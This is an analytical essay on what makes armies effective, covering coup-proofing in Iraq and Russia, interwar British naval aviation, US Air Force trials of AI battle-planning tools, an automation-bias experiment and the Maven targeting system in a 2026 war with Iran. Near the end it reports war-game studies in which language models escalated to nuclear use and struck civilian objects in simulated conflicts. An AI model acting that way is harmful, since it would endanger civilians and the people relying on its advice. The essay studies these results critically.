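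This objection applies less to Komer's argument, because he was trying to explain how the United States fought, not why it went to war. He can also compare the years before CORDS with the years after it, since the same agencies worked with the same ally in both periods but under different arrangements.

### Armies that rulers keep weak on purpose

The Americans organised some 140,000 South Vietnamese into large divisions, and Wohlstetter noticed that this gave the commanders enough independent power to threaten the government. President Ngo Dinh Diem, already suspicious, now had more reason not to delegate. His own generals overthrew and killed him in November 1963.

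Organising an army so that it cannot overthrow the ruler, known as *coup-proofing*, often makes it worse at fighting. In *Different Threats, Different Militaries*, Caitlin Talmadge (2016) describes how coup-proofing affects four practices that almost every army must have.

| Practice | Army organised for conventional war | Army organised to prevent coups |
|---|---|---|
| Promotion | Competent officers rise and poor ones lose their commands | Capable officers risk demotion or punishment |
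| Training | Frequent, realistic exercises for small and large units | Few exercises, with many restrictions |
| Command | One clear chain, with much left to officers in the field | Heavily centralised and confusing chains |
| Information | Units share it with each other and with political leaders | The ruler prevents them from sharing it |

The practices that win battles would also help an army seize the capital. Plotters need capable officers, units that have practised moving together, commanders who can act without permission, and a way to talk to one another. Talmadge argues that rulers who fear coups often hold technical skill back. Some earlier scholars thought rulers could safely encourage it, because skilled officers would better understand the risks of a coup.

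She estimates the risk of a coup from the strength of a country's political institutions and its history of conflict between politicians and officers. An analyst can observe both before a war, so her measure is less circular than Dupuy's effectiveness values.

A dictatorship can therefore have a good army if the ruler has little to fear from it. Talmadge counts North Vietnam, along with Israel and the United States, among the countries whose military practices came close to those suited to conventional war. Regimes that fear a coup may keep their armies weak even when they face a dangerous foreign enemy, and any change in their practices is likely to be slow and partial.

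### Iraq, 1980 to 1988

According to War on the Rocks, when Saddam Hussein went to war with Iran in 1980, Iraq had severe internal security problems but few serious external threats, and its army was organised mainly to prevent a coup. IDA, an American defence research institute, says that fear of a coup discouraged realistic exercises with live ammunition, because armed units moving around the country might provide a pretext for one. Saddam also limited training abroad on foreign weapons because he feared it would weaken soldiers' Iraqi nationalism. Some of the lack of training, however, was due to neglect and did nothing to protect the regime.

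Iraq invaded Iran in September 1980. By mid-1982 Iran had retaken most of the territory it had lost, and in 1986 it captured the Faw peninsula in southern Iraq. Saddam was now in serious danger of losing the war.

In *The Puzzle of Personalist Performance*, Talmadge (2013) uses declassified documents and new histories of the war to trace what happened next. As Saddam came to see the threats to him differently, he changed his policies on all four practices, and the army began to fight much better. In April 1988 it recaptured Faw in about two days.

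The same man ruled the same country throughout, so neither national culture nor the type of government can easily explain the improvement. Schooling is an unlikely cause too, since adults' education changes little in a few years. In these respects the case is more informative than Biddle and Long's data on many countries.

But the war had also changed by 1988. Iran was exhausted, and Iraq was using poison gas on a large scale and had received weapons and intelligence from abroad. Talmadge addresses alternative explanations but describes her study as developing a theory, and because the theory is partly built from the Iraqi case, it needs to be tested on others. Another IDA paper rates the Iraqi recovery less highly. It finds that military professionalism was rarely evident on either side, but also that the length and cost of the war forced both armies to learn.

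After the war Iraq's army became ineffective again, which Talmadge attributes to another change in Saddam's perception of threats and in the four practices. The return of the old practices is stronger evidence for this than the defeats of 1991 and 2003, which are weak evidence on their own because the United States would probably have beaten even a much better Iraqi army.

A small calculation shows why a ruler might rationally make these changes. Suppose that he keeps power only if he avoids both defeat and a coup, and that the two risks are independent. In a moderately dangerous war, tight control of the army leaves him a 20% chance of defeat and a 5% chance of a coup. Relaxing control cuts the risk of defeat to 10% but raises the risk of a coup to 20%. His chances of keeping power are

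$$0.80 \times 0.95 = 76\% \quad \text{with tight control,}$$

$$0.90 \times 0.80 = 72\% \quad \text{with looser control.}$$

He does slightly better with the weaker army. But if the war becomes so dangerous that his chance of defeat is 60% with tight control and 30% without it, his chance of keeping power is 38% with tight control and 56% without it, so he should relax control. The numbers are invented, but they show how a ruler who cares only about keeping power could weaken his army one year and strengthen it another without making a mistake.

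Defeat was less dangerous to Saddam than this calculation assumes. He lost Kuwait in 1991 but stayed in power for another 12 years, partly because loyal units crushed the uprisings that followed. From his point of view, an army that lost abroad but protected him at home had done its most important job. Promoting the ablest generals would have strengthened the army but might have put his own survival at risk. Only a ruler who has less to fear from his officers, or is willing to take that risk, can recover the military strength lost in this way.

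### Russia since 2022

Russia's invasion of Ukraine is a harder case for both explanations. In February 2022 its columns drove towards Kyiv while airborne troops landed at Hostomel airport, near the capital. The plan depended on Ukraine collapsing quickly. Many Russian soldiers learned only at the last moment that they were going to war. The Ukrainian government stayed in place, its forces ambushed the columns, and the Russians had left the Kyiv region by early April.

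Russia's leaders began the 2022 invasion of Ukraine by ordering a fast advance on several fronts, which could succeed only against weak resistance. Komer's account of Vietnam suggests that an army would instead start with its standard methods, which for Russia meant a concentrated attack behind heavy artillery fire. The army returned to relying on artillery in eastern Ukraine that spring and summer, and gained ground slowly with heavy losses.

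The most damaging early error therefore seems to have been the decision to invade, which rested on a false picture of Ukraine. Execution was poor too, with columns short of infantry, fuel and reliable radios. Secrecy probably made both problems worse, since officers who don't know a war is coming can't challenge the plan or prepare supplies.

An attacker who wants surprise will keep his plans secret even if he trusts every officer, so this secrecy does not show that Vladimir Putin feared a coup. It does look a little like coup-proofing, and Putin also has reason to watch his generals. In 2016 he created a National Guard that answers directly to him.

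The Russian army later adapted. When Ukraine received longer-range rockets in mid-2022, Russian commanders moved or dispersed their depots and headquarters. Russian minefields and trenches in the south helped stop Ukraine's offensive in 2023, and Russia greatly expanded its use of drones and glide bombs. This happened under the same ruler, so whatever coup-proofing existed did not prevent the army from learning at the tactical level.

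Fear of disloyalty may still have led Russia to remove some of its better commanders. Within weeks of the Wagner mercenary group's mutiny in June 2023, General Ivan Popov lost his command after complaining about his troops' exhaustion and their losses to Ukrainian artillery. General Sergei Surovikin, who had overseen the southern defences, also lost his post. Talmadge's theory would predict such dismissals after a mutiny, but leaders who feel secure also dismiss generals who criticise them or whose associates they distrust, so these two cases are only weak evidence for the theory.

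### British naval aviation between the wars

Poor organisation can waste a technical lead as well as a large army. Britain led the world in naval aviation at the end of the First World War, and had the first aircraft carrier with a full-length flight deck, HMS *Argus*. But in April 1918 the government had merged the navy's air service with the army's to create the Royal Air Force. For most of the next two decades the RAF controlled the aircraft that flew from British carriers, and gave them lower priority than bombers and the defence of Britain.

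Many experienced naval pilots had moved to the RAF, so the Royal Navy had few senior officers with flying experience. It regained full control of its aircraft only in 1939 and entered the war flying mostly biplanes. The American and Japanese navies had kept their own aviators and by then had larger carrier air groups and more modern aircraft.

The merger had some justification, because the army and navy had been competing for aircraft and engines, and German air raids had exposed the weakness of Britain's air defences. Tight budgets between the wars also limited naval aviation, as did the navy's decision in the late 1930s to armour its carriers' flight decks against bombs, which left room for fewer aircraft. The old biplanes could still be effective. In November 1940, 21 of them attacked the Italian fleet at Taranto and put three battleships out of action.

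### What a case can establish

Case histories are most useful for checking the order of events, which a regression on hundreds of battles would miss. If Talmadge is right about Iraq, Saddam's fear of defeat should have grown first, followed by the new rules on promotion and training, and then by better results in battle. If the victories had come before the new rules, she would need another explanation. Similarly, Komer can point out that officials called pacification essential for years, but the large programme began only after CORDS existed.

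Case histories can't show how common the problem is, however many there are, because historians and officials tend to write about organisations after something has gone wrong. If eight out of ten defeated armies rotated their officers too quickly, that would be little evidence that rotation caused their defeats unless we knew what share of victorious armies did the same. The United States also sent soldiers home after a limited period during the Korean War.

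Participants also have reputations to protect. Komer acknowledges that he can't be fully objective about events he took part in, and in his report he judges pacification, the programme he ran, more favourably than almost any other. Outside historians have less at stake but depend heavily on which records survive.

The value of a better leader is even harder to judge. Komer describes his preferred strategy as a historical "if". It would have required Diem's government to run an effective rural programme before 1965, and Komer isn't sure that any amount of American pressure could have made it do so. He could document that McNamara's doubts did not lead to new orders for the troops in 1966. If they had, the Viet Cong and the North Vietnamese would have changed their own methods in response, and Komer had no way to observe how.

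## Experiments that compare AI and human military planning

An experimenter can give two planners the same problem and compare their answers, which historians can't do with a past war. The US Air Force did this three times in 2025, in a series called the Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming, or DASH. The participants were *battle managers*, who direct aircraft and weapons during an operation. At an unclassified site in Las Vegas, they worked on simulated problems alongside software built by companies and the Air Force.

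Each trial covered a different step in planning, according to SIGNAL Media's *Navigating ‘Human-in-the-Loop’ and ‘Human-on-the-Loop’*. The first was about deciding which actions against a target are possible, permissible and desirable, the second about choosing weapons, and the third about complete courses of action. The organisers also wanted to learn whether companies could supply useful tools quickly, and whether the Air Force's map of battle decisions, which has more than 50 decision points, was sound.

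### DASH-2: ten plans in eight seconds

For the second trial, in summer 2025, seven teams of developers watched crews match weapons to targets by hand, then had two weeks to build tools for the job. Major General Robert Claude, a member of the group that runs the trials, told reporters that people using traditional methods produced three courses of action in about 16 minutes, while the software produced ten in roughly eight seconds.

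The software therefore finished in 1/120 of the time. Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025) compared the time per plan instead and got a 400-fold difference. Colonel John Ohlund, who directs the group, put the difference at only 16-fold, and *How the US Air Force Is Building AI Into Battle Management* (Collins, 2026) repeats his figure. He may have been counting a different part of the work.

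Officials also differed on how many of the plans were usable. Henley's official account, *Air Force experiments with AI, boosts battle management speed and accuracy*, puts the software's accuracy on par with people's. General Claude said some of the plans weren't completely viable. His example, in The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations*, was a plan that picks an infrared-guided weapon without allowing for cloud. It takes an expert to catch a mistake like that. Claude had no obvious reason to criticize his own group's work, so his caution carries some weight.

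Both officials could be right if the crews' own plans contained as many mistakes. Henley gives a validity score for only one tool, 70%, and says a single change to its algorithm would have raised the score above 90%. But a correction that developers work out after seeing the test problems may help less on new ones.

The number of suggestions could also be a problem. Two companies' tools each produced more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour. An officer who spent ten seconds on each would need almost 17 hours to look through one tool's output. The tools ranked their suggestions, so in practice the officer would read only the top few. If each suggestion has a 70% chance of being sound and the errors are independent, the top three will all be bad less than 3% of the time. But a tool that doesn't account for clouds will probably make the same mistake in all three.

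### DASH-3: 97% against 48%

That autumn, American, Canadian and British operators had an hour to solve a more varied set of problems. Some were standard, such as planning an airstrike or rerouting aircraft whose base had been damaged. Others were more obscure, such as investigating a strange electromagnetic signal or protecting a disabled Navy ship as it drifted. Six companies and an Air Force team supplied the software.

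The operators typically took around 19 minutes to produce courses of action, and the Air Force judged 48% of their plans viable and tactically valid. Henley's *Human-machine teaming in battle management* reports that AI systems could produce plans in under a minute, and that the best of them reached 97%. The gap in quality is more striking than the gap in speed, because in DASH-2 the software had only matched people's accuracy.

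Ohlund listed several reasons for caution in Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment*. The organisers had deliberately taken the operators outside their normal training and put them under stress. Most knew air operations, but the problems also involved space, cyber and electronic warfare. One participant was an enlisted airman with two years' training. The operators also lacked the classified networks they normally use.

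People and software received the same briefing, about 20 pages of guidance and weapons data, and the people often forgot or misremembered parts of it. The company with the best tool had reformatted all the data in advance so that its software could read it. If the 19 minutes and the one minute are meant to measure the time planning takes, the hours spent reformatting should count too.

The humans would probably have scored higher on familiar problems. But armies also face unfamiliar problems in war, as the Americans did in Vietnam, and a planner that remembers every page of a new briefing would be useful then.

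The DASH-3 simulation could not fully include weather, so staff introduced its effects by hand, for example by announcing that an airfield had closed. The 97% score is therefore weak evidence that a tool would avoid the kind of mistake General Claude had described and notice when clouds made a weapon useless.

Reporting only the best of several tools overstates how good such software generally is. If seven equally good tools each produced valid plans 90% of the time, and the judges scored 33 plans from each, there would be about a two-in-three chance that at least one tool scored 97% or more by luck. Such luck could add several percentage points, but it could not explain the whole gap between 48% and 97%. This selection matters less to a buyer, who can choose the best tool, than to someone judging the software as a whole.

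The Air Force sponsored the trial, judged the plans and released the results. Neither Henley nor Breaking Defense reports how many plans the judges scored, exactly what counted as viable, or whether the judges knew which plans came from software. They also don't give a score for people and software working together, which is how the Air Force intends to use these tools. One operator, Lieutenant Ashley Nguyen, described some of the output as "about 80% solutions" that gave her a good starting point.

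The scores also describe plans on paper. No enemy had a chance to respond to them, and no unit had to carry them out.

The Air Force has since tried to connect tools that handle different steps. In May 2026 it ran a two-week experiment called MASH, in which each simulation used three tools. *USAF Sees Faster Decision-Making Speed in MASH ABMS Experiment* (Host, 2026) quotes Ohlund as saying that early results showed much faster decisions but that analysis was still under way. It gives no figures. In July, a Space Force officer led a joint crew in another DASH trial. ExecutiveGov's *DAF Advances AI, C2 Modernization in Latest DASH Experiment* mentions data on the crew's workload but no scores for speed or validity.

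Errors can build up when tools feed their results to one another. In the Air Force's scheme, generating courses of action is one of 13 steps towards an executable plan. If software handled every step, got each one right 97% of the time and never corrected an earlier mistake, only 67% of plans would be sound. Williamson's model of control loss uses the same arithmetic. Having people check the work between steps could improve the result, but it would use up some of the time the software had saved.

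### How much time faster planning saves

The value of a faster plan depends on how long the other steps of an operation take. *Architecture of an AI-Based Automated Course of Action Generation System* (Park, Shim and Kim, 2026) divides an operation into planning, preparation, execution and assessment. It divides planning into four parts, only one of which is developing courses of action.

Suppose a *kill chain* (finding a target, checking and approving it, striking it, and assessing the result) takes three hours. If software cuts the time needed to generate a plan from 19 minutes to one, the whole sequence takes 162 minutes instead of 180, which is 10% less. Even an instant plan would save only 10.6%.

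In general, if planning takes up a share $p$ of the cycle and software makes it $k$ times faster, the share of time saved is

$$p\left(1-\frac{1}{k}\right).$$

With planning 19 times faster, as in the example, the saving depends almost entirely on $p$.

| Planning time before | Whole cycle before | Whole cycle after | Time saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 19 minutes | 180 minutes | 162 minutes | 10% |
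| 90 minutes | 180 minutes | about 95 minutes | 47% |
| 19 minutes | 30 minutes | 12 minutes | 60% |

The last row could describe a crew rerouting aircraft that are already in the air, where very little happens between the decision and the action. Software might also help revise a plan during a battle. *Autonomous generation of different courses of action in mechanized combat operations* (2025) reports that simulation-based software could, at least in some scenarios, analyse alternatives fast enough to help a commander during a ground battle. How the commander and the software should work together remained an open question.

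In the three-hour example, better plans would help more than faster ones. A headquarters that works around the clock completes eight cycles a day. If 48% of its plans are sound, it carries out 3.8 sound plans a day. The faster cycle alone raises this to 4.3, while increasing the share of sound plans to 97% at the original speed raises it to 7.8. The example exaggerates the benefit of better plans because it assumes nobody notices bad ones before acting on them. But it shows why the disagreement about viability in DASH-2 matters more than whether the software was 16 or 400 times faster.

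Software could also help by freeing officers for other work, as the Maven targeting system reportedly did for an American corps.

### Over-reliance and distrust

An officer with an AI adviser may accept bad advice because it came from a machine (*automation bias*) or reject good advice for the same reason (*algorithm aversion*). *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Resnick Samotin, 2026) looked for both mistakes in 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, and compared them with 702 members of the public in nine countries who were 25 or younger and had been to university.

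Participants had to decide whether an aircraft was friendly or hostile from the taper of its wings and the shape of its wing tips and tail. After five practice rounds they did ten more, with 7 or 10 seconds for each and part of the aircraft hidden. In most rounds they then received advice and could change their answer. The researchers said it came from either an AI or a human analyst, described the adviser as either extensively tested or still in testing, and decided at random whether the advice was right.

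The main comparison covers the AI's advice in the easier rounds, where participants could see enough to check it. The cadets switched to a wrong answer on the AI's advice in 3.9% of trials, and the public did so in 9.0%. After adjusting for differences such as age, sex and knowledge of AI, Kahn and colleagues estimate that cadets followed wrong advice 8.3% of the time and the public 18.2%.

The two groups hardly differed in distrust. By the researchers' measure, cadets rejected correct advice in 44.4% of trials and the public in 45.1%. These rates are probably too high. The researchers say the analysis covers only advice that contradicted the participant's first answer, which should be about half of all advice, since there were two possible answers and the advice was right or wrong at random. Yet the analysis includes 516 trials by cadets, who received AI advice in only about 520 of the easier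 rounds. The figures therefore seem to include rounds in which the AI and the cadet agreed. If so, a cadet who kept a correct answer after the AI confirmed it was counted as distrustful.

The researchers suggest that training may explain why cadets relied less on bad advice. All cadets learn about AI and military technology, and they paid more attention to how well tested an adviser was. They changed their answers in 8.5% of trials when the adviser had been extensively tested and 4.6% when it had not. Whether the adviser was a human or an AI made little difference.

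But the experiment did not isolate the effect of training. West Point selects its students, and in the practice rounds the cadets identified 77% of the aircraft correctly, compared with 52% for the public. The public also took the test three years earlier, in 2022. Within the combined sample, people who knew more about AI were no less likely to follow wrong advice, which is some evidence against the idea that AI lessons made the difference. A better test would be to teach AI to a random half of the cadets and compare them with the other half.

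Whether it does more harm to override the software or to accept its plans uncritically depends on how reliable the software is. If an officer's own plans are sound 48% of the time and the software's 97%, overriding the software in half of all cases lowers the result to about 73%, which loses half of the gain. Accepting every plan would let through bad ones only 3% of the time. Uncritical acceptance would be much more dangerous with software that is right 70% of the time.

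Good software also makes people less watchful. Kahn and colleagues cite a review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that people made more automation-bias errors with consistently accurate systems than with systems whose accuracy varied. Officers may therefore be less likely to catch the few mistakes that a very good AI planner makes.

Distrust of automated systems can also be deadly. In 1988 the American cruiser *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner. According to the same researchers, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew rejected the identification under stress.

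### Language models in war games

The DASH trials had no opponent who could adapt. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had language models play opposing national leaders in a simulated nuclear crisis, so each side could adapt to the other. OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash played 21 games totalling 329 turns, mostly against each other but sometimes against copies of themselves.

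Each turn, both sides first assessed the situation and predicted the opponent's next move. Each then announced an intention and secretly chose an action that didn't have to match it. The 30 possible actions ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. Both sides moved at once, so neither could wait and react to the other's action. Occasionally the simulation replaced a chosen action with a more aggressive one to represent an accident, and only the side that had the accident knew it was accidental.

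Excluding games between copies of the same model, Claude Sonnet 4 won 67% of its games, GPT-5.2 won 50% and Gemini 3 Flash won 33%. These averages combine games with and without a deadline, which had very different results.

| Model | Wins without a deadline | Wins with a deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 6 of 6 | 2 of 6 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0 of 4 | 6 of 8 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1 of 4 | 3 of 8 |

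GPT-5.2 lost all three of its games against Claude Sonnet 4 that had no deadline and won all three that had one. In open-ended games it was usually restrained, and its opponents came to treat escalation against it as safe. When a deadline made defeat imminent, it became far more aggressive. In one game, Claude Sonnet 4 was close to victory on turn 11 of 12 and treated GPT-5.2's restraint as weakness. GPT-5.2 then threatened a strategic nuclear attack and won.

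A test without an opponent can't reveal this kind of failure. Claude Sonnet 4 had been predicting its rivals' moves quite accurately, but the pattern it relied on stopped holding when the stakes changed. The numbers are small, though, and the deadlines were tied to particular scenarios, so Payne could not fully separate the effect of time pressure from the effect of the scenario's story.

The models also used nuclear weapons in most of their games. Claude Sonnet 4 used tactical or strategic ones in 86% of its games, Gemini 3 Flash in 79% and GPT-5.2 in 64%. All-out nuclear war occurred three times, once because Gemini 3 Flash deliberately chose it and twice because a simulated accident escalated an already extreme choice by GPT-5.2. No model chose any of the eight options that involved a concession, even when it was losing.

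Winning the game is a poor measure of decision quality if the winner used nuclear weapons. A government that relied on such a model in a crisis might win more confrontations and still be much worse off. The models may also have escalated partly because they treated the crisis as a simulation in which nobody would die. Since they played only each other, the results can't show whether they would beat human leaders.

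An earlier experiment, *Human vs. Machine* (2024), compared human experts with language models in a two-move war game between the United States and China. The two groups behaved similarly on about half of the 21 possible actions and differed systematically on the rest. The models' aggressiveness depended on whether the researchers asked them to simulate a discussion among the players or only to state the players' actions. An army would therefore have to test the instructions along with the model. The models are now several generations old, so the exact differences may no longer hold.

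A tactically sound plan can also be illegal. In *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War*, Drinkall (2025) ran 90 simulated conflicts with GPT-4o, Gemini-2.5 and LLaMA-3.1, general-purpose models without special military training. All three chose to strike civilian objects, which the laws of war forbid. LLaMA-3.1 did so an average of 3.47 times per simulation, compared with 0.90 for Gemini-2.5. The models also tolerated more civilian harm as a conflict went on, with the average value on Drinkall's scale of expected civilian casualties rising from 16.5 in early turns to 27.7 in late ones. A short planning test that scores each problem separately would not detect this increase.

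### What a fair test would need

Public evaluations of software that handles military planning from start to finish remain limited, as Park and colleagues note, partly because armies keep such systems secret. A fair test would compare full staffs rather than a few operators. The organisers would randomly assign officers to work with or without the software, and both groups would use systems they had trained with. The time developers spent preparing data would count as planning time. The organisers would also run the software alone to see whether the officers improved its plans or made them worse.

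Each staff would then play out its plan against another staff that was trying to win. The two would swap sides between games, so that neither benefited from an easier position. During each game the organisers would cut communications, delay supplies and feed in false reports, because the plan that looks best on paper may fail if a single fuel convoy is late. An outside body would judge the results without knowing which staff had used the software, by criteria it had published beforehand, including losses, ground taken and civilian deaths.

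Such a test would be expensive, but a larger advantage would take fewer games to detect. Suppose two staffs are evenly matched without the software. If the software raised its side's share of wins to 75%, about 30 games would give an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual significance level. If it raised the share only to 60%, the organisers would need nearly 200. They should also let the same opponents play repeatedly, because a staff that keeps losing to the software may learn to predict its plans.

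## AI-assisted command in the field: the Maven system and the 2026 Iran war

The Air Force's planning trials had no real enemy. When the United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026, American commanders used AI software against a country that could hide its weapons, wait and hit back. The central piece of that software was the Maven Smart System, which the data company Palantir builds for the Pentagon.

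### What Maven does and what people decide

Maven puts drone video, satellite images, radar, documents and other intelligence on one map. Central Command, the American headquarters for the Middle East, drew on 179 data sources through it in 2024, according to *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, an explainer from the Washington think tank CSIS.

Image-recognition software marks objects that may be military targets, and analysts check the marks. After an officer selects a target, Maven ranks the aircraft or other weapons that could attack it, taking account of distance, fuel and time. The officer picks one, orders the strike and follows the result on the same screen. Language models let staff ask questions about the data in plain English and summarize long documents.

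People therefore still confirm the target, choose the weapon and give the order. Military lawyers and senior commanders have traditionally reviewed strikes as well. But the software determines much of what they look at, and how long they can spend on it depends on the pace of the operation.

Drew Cukor, the Marine colonel who first ran the project, recalled that analysts used to spend 97% of their time collecting data and only 3% analysing it. He was probably exaggerating, but if he was even roughly right, software that halved the time spent collecting would leave about 17 times as many hours for analysis. An army could use those hours to examine each target more carefully or to approve many more targets.

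### From a pilot project to general use

Robert Work, then deputy defence secretary, started Project Maven in April 2017 to apply machine learning to drone footage, because American forces were recording far more than their analysts could watch. Satellite images pose the same problem, and in 2022 an executive at the satellite company Maxar told CSIS that one analyst would need 85 years to review a single day of the company's images. Google was an early partner but left in 2018 after its employees protested, and Palantir replaced it.

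The army first assigned an intelligence brigade to the project. Cukor wanted to connect intelligence more closely with operations, and he found a willing partner in the 18th Airborne Corps, which often deploys at short notice. *Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco, 2024) describes what followed, based on interviews with soldiers, officials and contractors and a visit to one of the corps's exercises.

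In a series of exercises called Scarlet Dragon, soldiers practised the whole sequence from finding a target to firing at it, first in simulations and later with live rounds. Developers produced a new version of the software every 90 days, in time for the next exercise, and some of their engineers worked beside the soldiers. When a change in the weather made an algorithm less accurate, the soldiers noticed and the developers improved it. Parnas thought military software needed this kind of repair in the field, and the exercises let soldiers and developers do much of it before a war.

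The contracts made these changes possible. About 70% of the money came through a research arrangement that let the officers set and revise goals without fixing detailed requirements in advance. At least 21 companies took part. The contractor that managed them could add or drop a company quickly, and sometimes gave two companies the same task to see which did it better.

The officers in charge had an unusual combination of knowledge: artillery, software and purchasing rules. Their commander, General Michael Kurilla, judged progress by how efficiently the corps handled targets, so the officers could abandon a plan that wasn't working. He later championed the same approach as head of Central Command.

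Other parts of the military resisted. Intelligence officials had expected to spend the money on their own work, and some soldiers thought the software was useless until they had used it. Some companies worked at a loss or before they had a signed contract, a risk many start-ups can't afford. Until 2026 the system also lacked secure long-term funding.

In March 2026 Steve Feinberg, the deputy defence secretary, ordered the Pentagon to make Maven a "program of record", which gives it a regular place in the budget. The limit on Palantir's Maven contract had risen from $480 million in May 2024 to $1.3 billion a year later, according to Tom's Hardware's *Pentagon formalizes Palantir's Maven AI as a core military system*. Terrill's *US Marine Corps makes Maven available service-wide* (2026) reports that the Marine Corps gave dozens of units access in August 2025 and that a new licence opened the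 system to every Marine command in October 2026.

Nine years passed between the pilot and the order for permanent funding, three times the purchasing delay in the argument for a $10 billion conquest. But American forces already had the software during the Kabul airlift of 2021, and in 2022 they used it to give Ukraine target coordinates. A small group with a powerful patron had bypassed the normal process, much as CORDS did in Vietnam.

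The wider organisation changed more slowly. In April 2025 the Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress, found that the Pentagon had no framework to guide the joint command network that Maven now belongs to. The services were duplicating one another's work, and few people knew what earlier experiments had found. ExecutiveGov's *Cameron Stanley* quotes the Pentagon's chief AI officer as saying Maven has replaced "six, eight, ten" older systems. He also said security approval for new software can still take up to 18 months.

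Maven has also made the Pentagon dependent on outside companies. Its language models came from Anthropic, the only leading AI company whose models then ran on the necessary classified networks. In 2026 Anthropic refused to allow "any lawful use" of its models or to drop its restrictions on mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous lethal weapons. The Pentagon labelled the company a supply chain risk, President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using its models within six months, and Anthropic went to court. A military that builds its routines around one supplier's model gives that supplier some influence over what it can do, and a dispute between them can force the military to rebuild those routines in wartime.

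Transportation Command, which moves American troops and cargo, adapted quickly once the war had begun. It put data specialists on its operations floor and asked them for a first version of each new tool within 24 hours. They built about 33 tools in two weeks, and about half remain in use, according to The Vanguard USA's *Transcom built about 33 AI apps in Iran war, official says*. One tool summarises the previous day's movements in about 15 seconds, a job that used to take four to five hours of staff time. These figures all come from one interview with one official, and nobody has checked them independently. Still, by discarding about half of the tools within months, the command avoided some of the usual cost of a bad purchase.

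### Twenty people instead of two thousand

The most striking claim about Maven's efficiency is that a targeting cell of about 20 people in the 18th Airborne Corps matched one of more than 2,000 in the 2003 Iraq war. The corps chose a high standard, since many regard the Iraq cell as the most efficient in American military history.

The evidence is much weaker than the claim. The corps achieved the result in exercises, where the targets didn't hide or shoot back. Probasco gives no source for the staffing figures and does not define the performance the two cells shared, partly because details of a system in use are sensitive. The smaller staffing figure also leaves out the programmers at the companies involved.

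Even if the hundredfold saving is real, it would apply to only one part of an army. Moving 1,980 people from targeting to other work frees 1.3% of a force of 150,000. The saving would be worth more than that if a shortage of approved targets had been holding up the rest of the force, and less if the force had been short of missiles.

One officer estimated that he could make 80 targeting decisions an hour with Maven, compared with 30 without it. That is about 2.7 times as many, and it cuts the average time per decision from two minutes to 45 seconds. If this estimate and the claimed staff saving are both roughly right, most of the saving must come from the work that surrounds a decision, such as gathering images and passing messages between systems, because judging whether to attack speeds up much less.

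Army leaders hope such a cell will eventually make 1,000 good decisions an hour, including decisions to reject a target. If 20 people split these decisions equally, each person would have 72 seconds per decision.

Other estimates are even less well supported. An unnamed official told the journalist Katrina Manson, for her book *Project Maven*, that image recognition made targeting ten times faster and that language models made it a further five times faster. CSIS describes the first day of bombing in Iran as a tenfold increase over what was possible before Maven, but does not explain how it arrived at that figure.

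The Washington Institute's *AI Accelerated U.S. Operations in Iran* reports a narrower claim that is easier to believe. The head of Air Force Special Operations Command said that AI had cut the time needed to send threat warnings to aircrews from 20 or 30 minutes to two or three seconds. An aircraft flying at 300 miles an hour covers 100 miles in 20 minutes, so a slow warning could easily arrive after the aircraft has reached the danger. Here, a faster warning is useful even without a better plan or more weapons.

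### The war from February to December 2026

American and Israeli forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the campaign, which the United States called Operation Epic Fury. They killed Iran's supreme leader, Ayatollah Ali Khamenei, whose son later replaced him. On the same day, American missiles hit a girls' school in the southern town of Minab.

The total passed 2,000 within 96 hours and 13,000 within 38 days. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) gives the 13,000 figure for the first month, which would make the average somewhat higher. The totals are rounded, but they allow a rough calculation of the pace.

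| Period | Targets struck | Average per day |
|---|---|---|
| First 24 hours | about 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Next 3 days | about 1,000 | about 330 |
| Next 34 days | about 11,000 | about 320 |

After the first day, the pace fell by about two thirds. The first day probably benefited from targets and missions that planners had prepared in advance. From then on, the limit was more likely the supply of aircraft, weapons and worthwhile targets than the speed of the software. In March the director of the agency that then oversaw Maven said the system could generate 1,000 targeting recommendations an hour, enough to cover all 13,000 targets in 13 hours.

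By April, useful targets were becoming scarce. Pentagon officials told Politico they could keep working through a list of less and less valuable ones, according to *У США закінчуються цілі для ударів в Ірані*, UNIAN's Ukrainian summary of the report. Iran's remaining missiles were probably in hardened bunkers. American intelligence believed that up to half of its launchers had survived, thanks to underground bases, mobility and dispersal. These are old methods, and Biddle's theory would predict that they still work against a better-equipped attacker.

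A ceasefire began on 18 June and broke down on 8 July. President Trump said on 10 July that talks would continue but that the ceasefire was over, as The Straits Times' *Trump* (2026) reported. American forces then bombed targets around the Strait of Hormuz, the route for much of the Gulf's oil, for 13 consecutive nights.

On 24 July Trump paused the bombing. Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, had advised him that the strikes had reduced Iran's ability to attack ships but had used up most of the available targets, according to Ynet's *CENTCOM chief urged halt to Hormuz strikes as targets ran out* (2026). Cooper was describing the campaign around the strait, though some later accounts suggest that the Americans had run out of targets across Iran. Mail.ru's *Axios*, a Russian summary of the Axios report, adds that about 20% of the targets for Epic Fury remained. If the 13,000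 strikes covered the other 80%, more than 3,000 targets were left.

Weapons were also running short. By April, American forces had used more than 1,200 Patriot interceptors, which cost more than $4 million each. Ynet's *US faces 4-year missile rebuild as Iran nuclear sites remain possible targets* reports that they had also fired over 1,000 Tomahawk cruise missiles and about 1,100 air-launched JASSM cruise missiles, which could take almost four years to replace. The chairman of the Joint Chiefs warned that a return to large-scale fighting could dangerously reduce the stock of interceptors. Faster targeting could not relieve this shortage and probably helped cause it, since a force that approves targets faster can also use up its missiles faster.

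The war had no conclusive outcome by late November, nearly nine months after it began. In early December, Iran insisted that the strait would stay closed until the United States met seven conditions, while the American military said the shipping lanes were open. The United States was blockading Iranian ports and had turned back or redirected 163 vessels. CBS News' *Live Updates* also reported that at least 19 ships had come under attack in or near the strait between 1 and 27 November, and that oil still cost over 30% more than before the war.

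### The school at Minab

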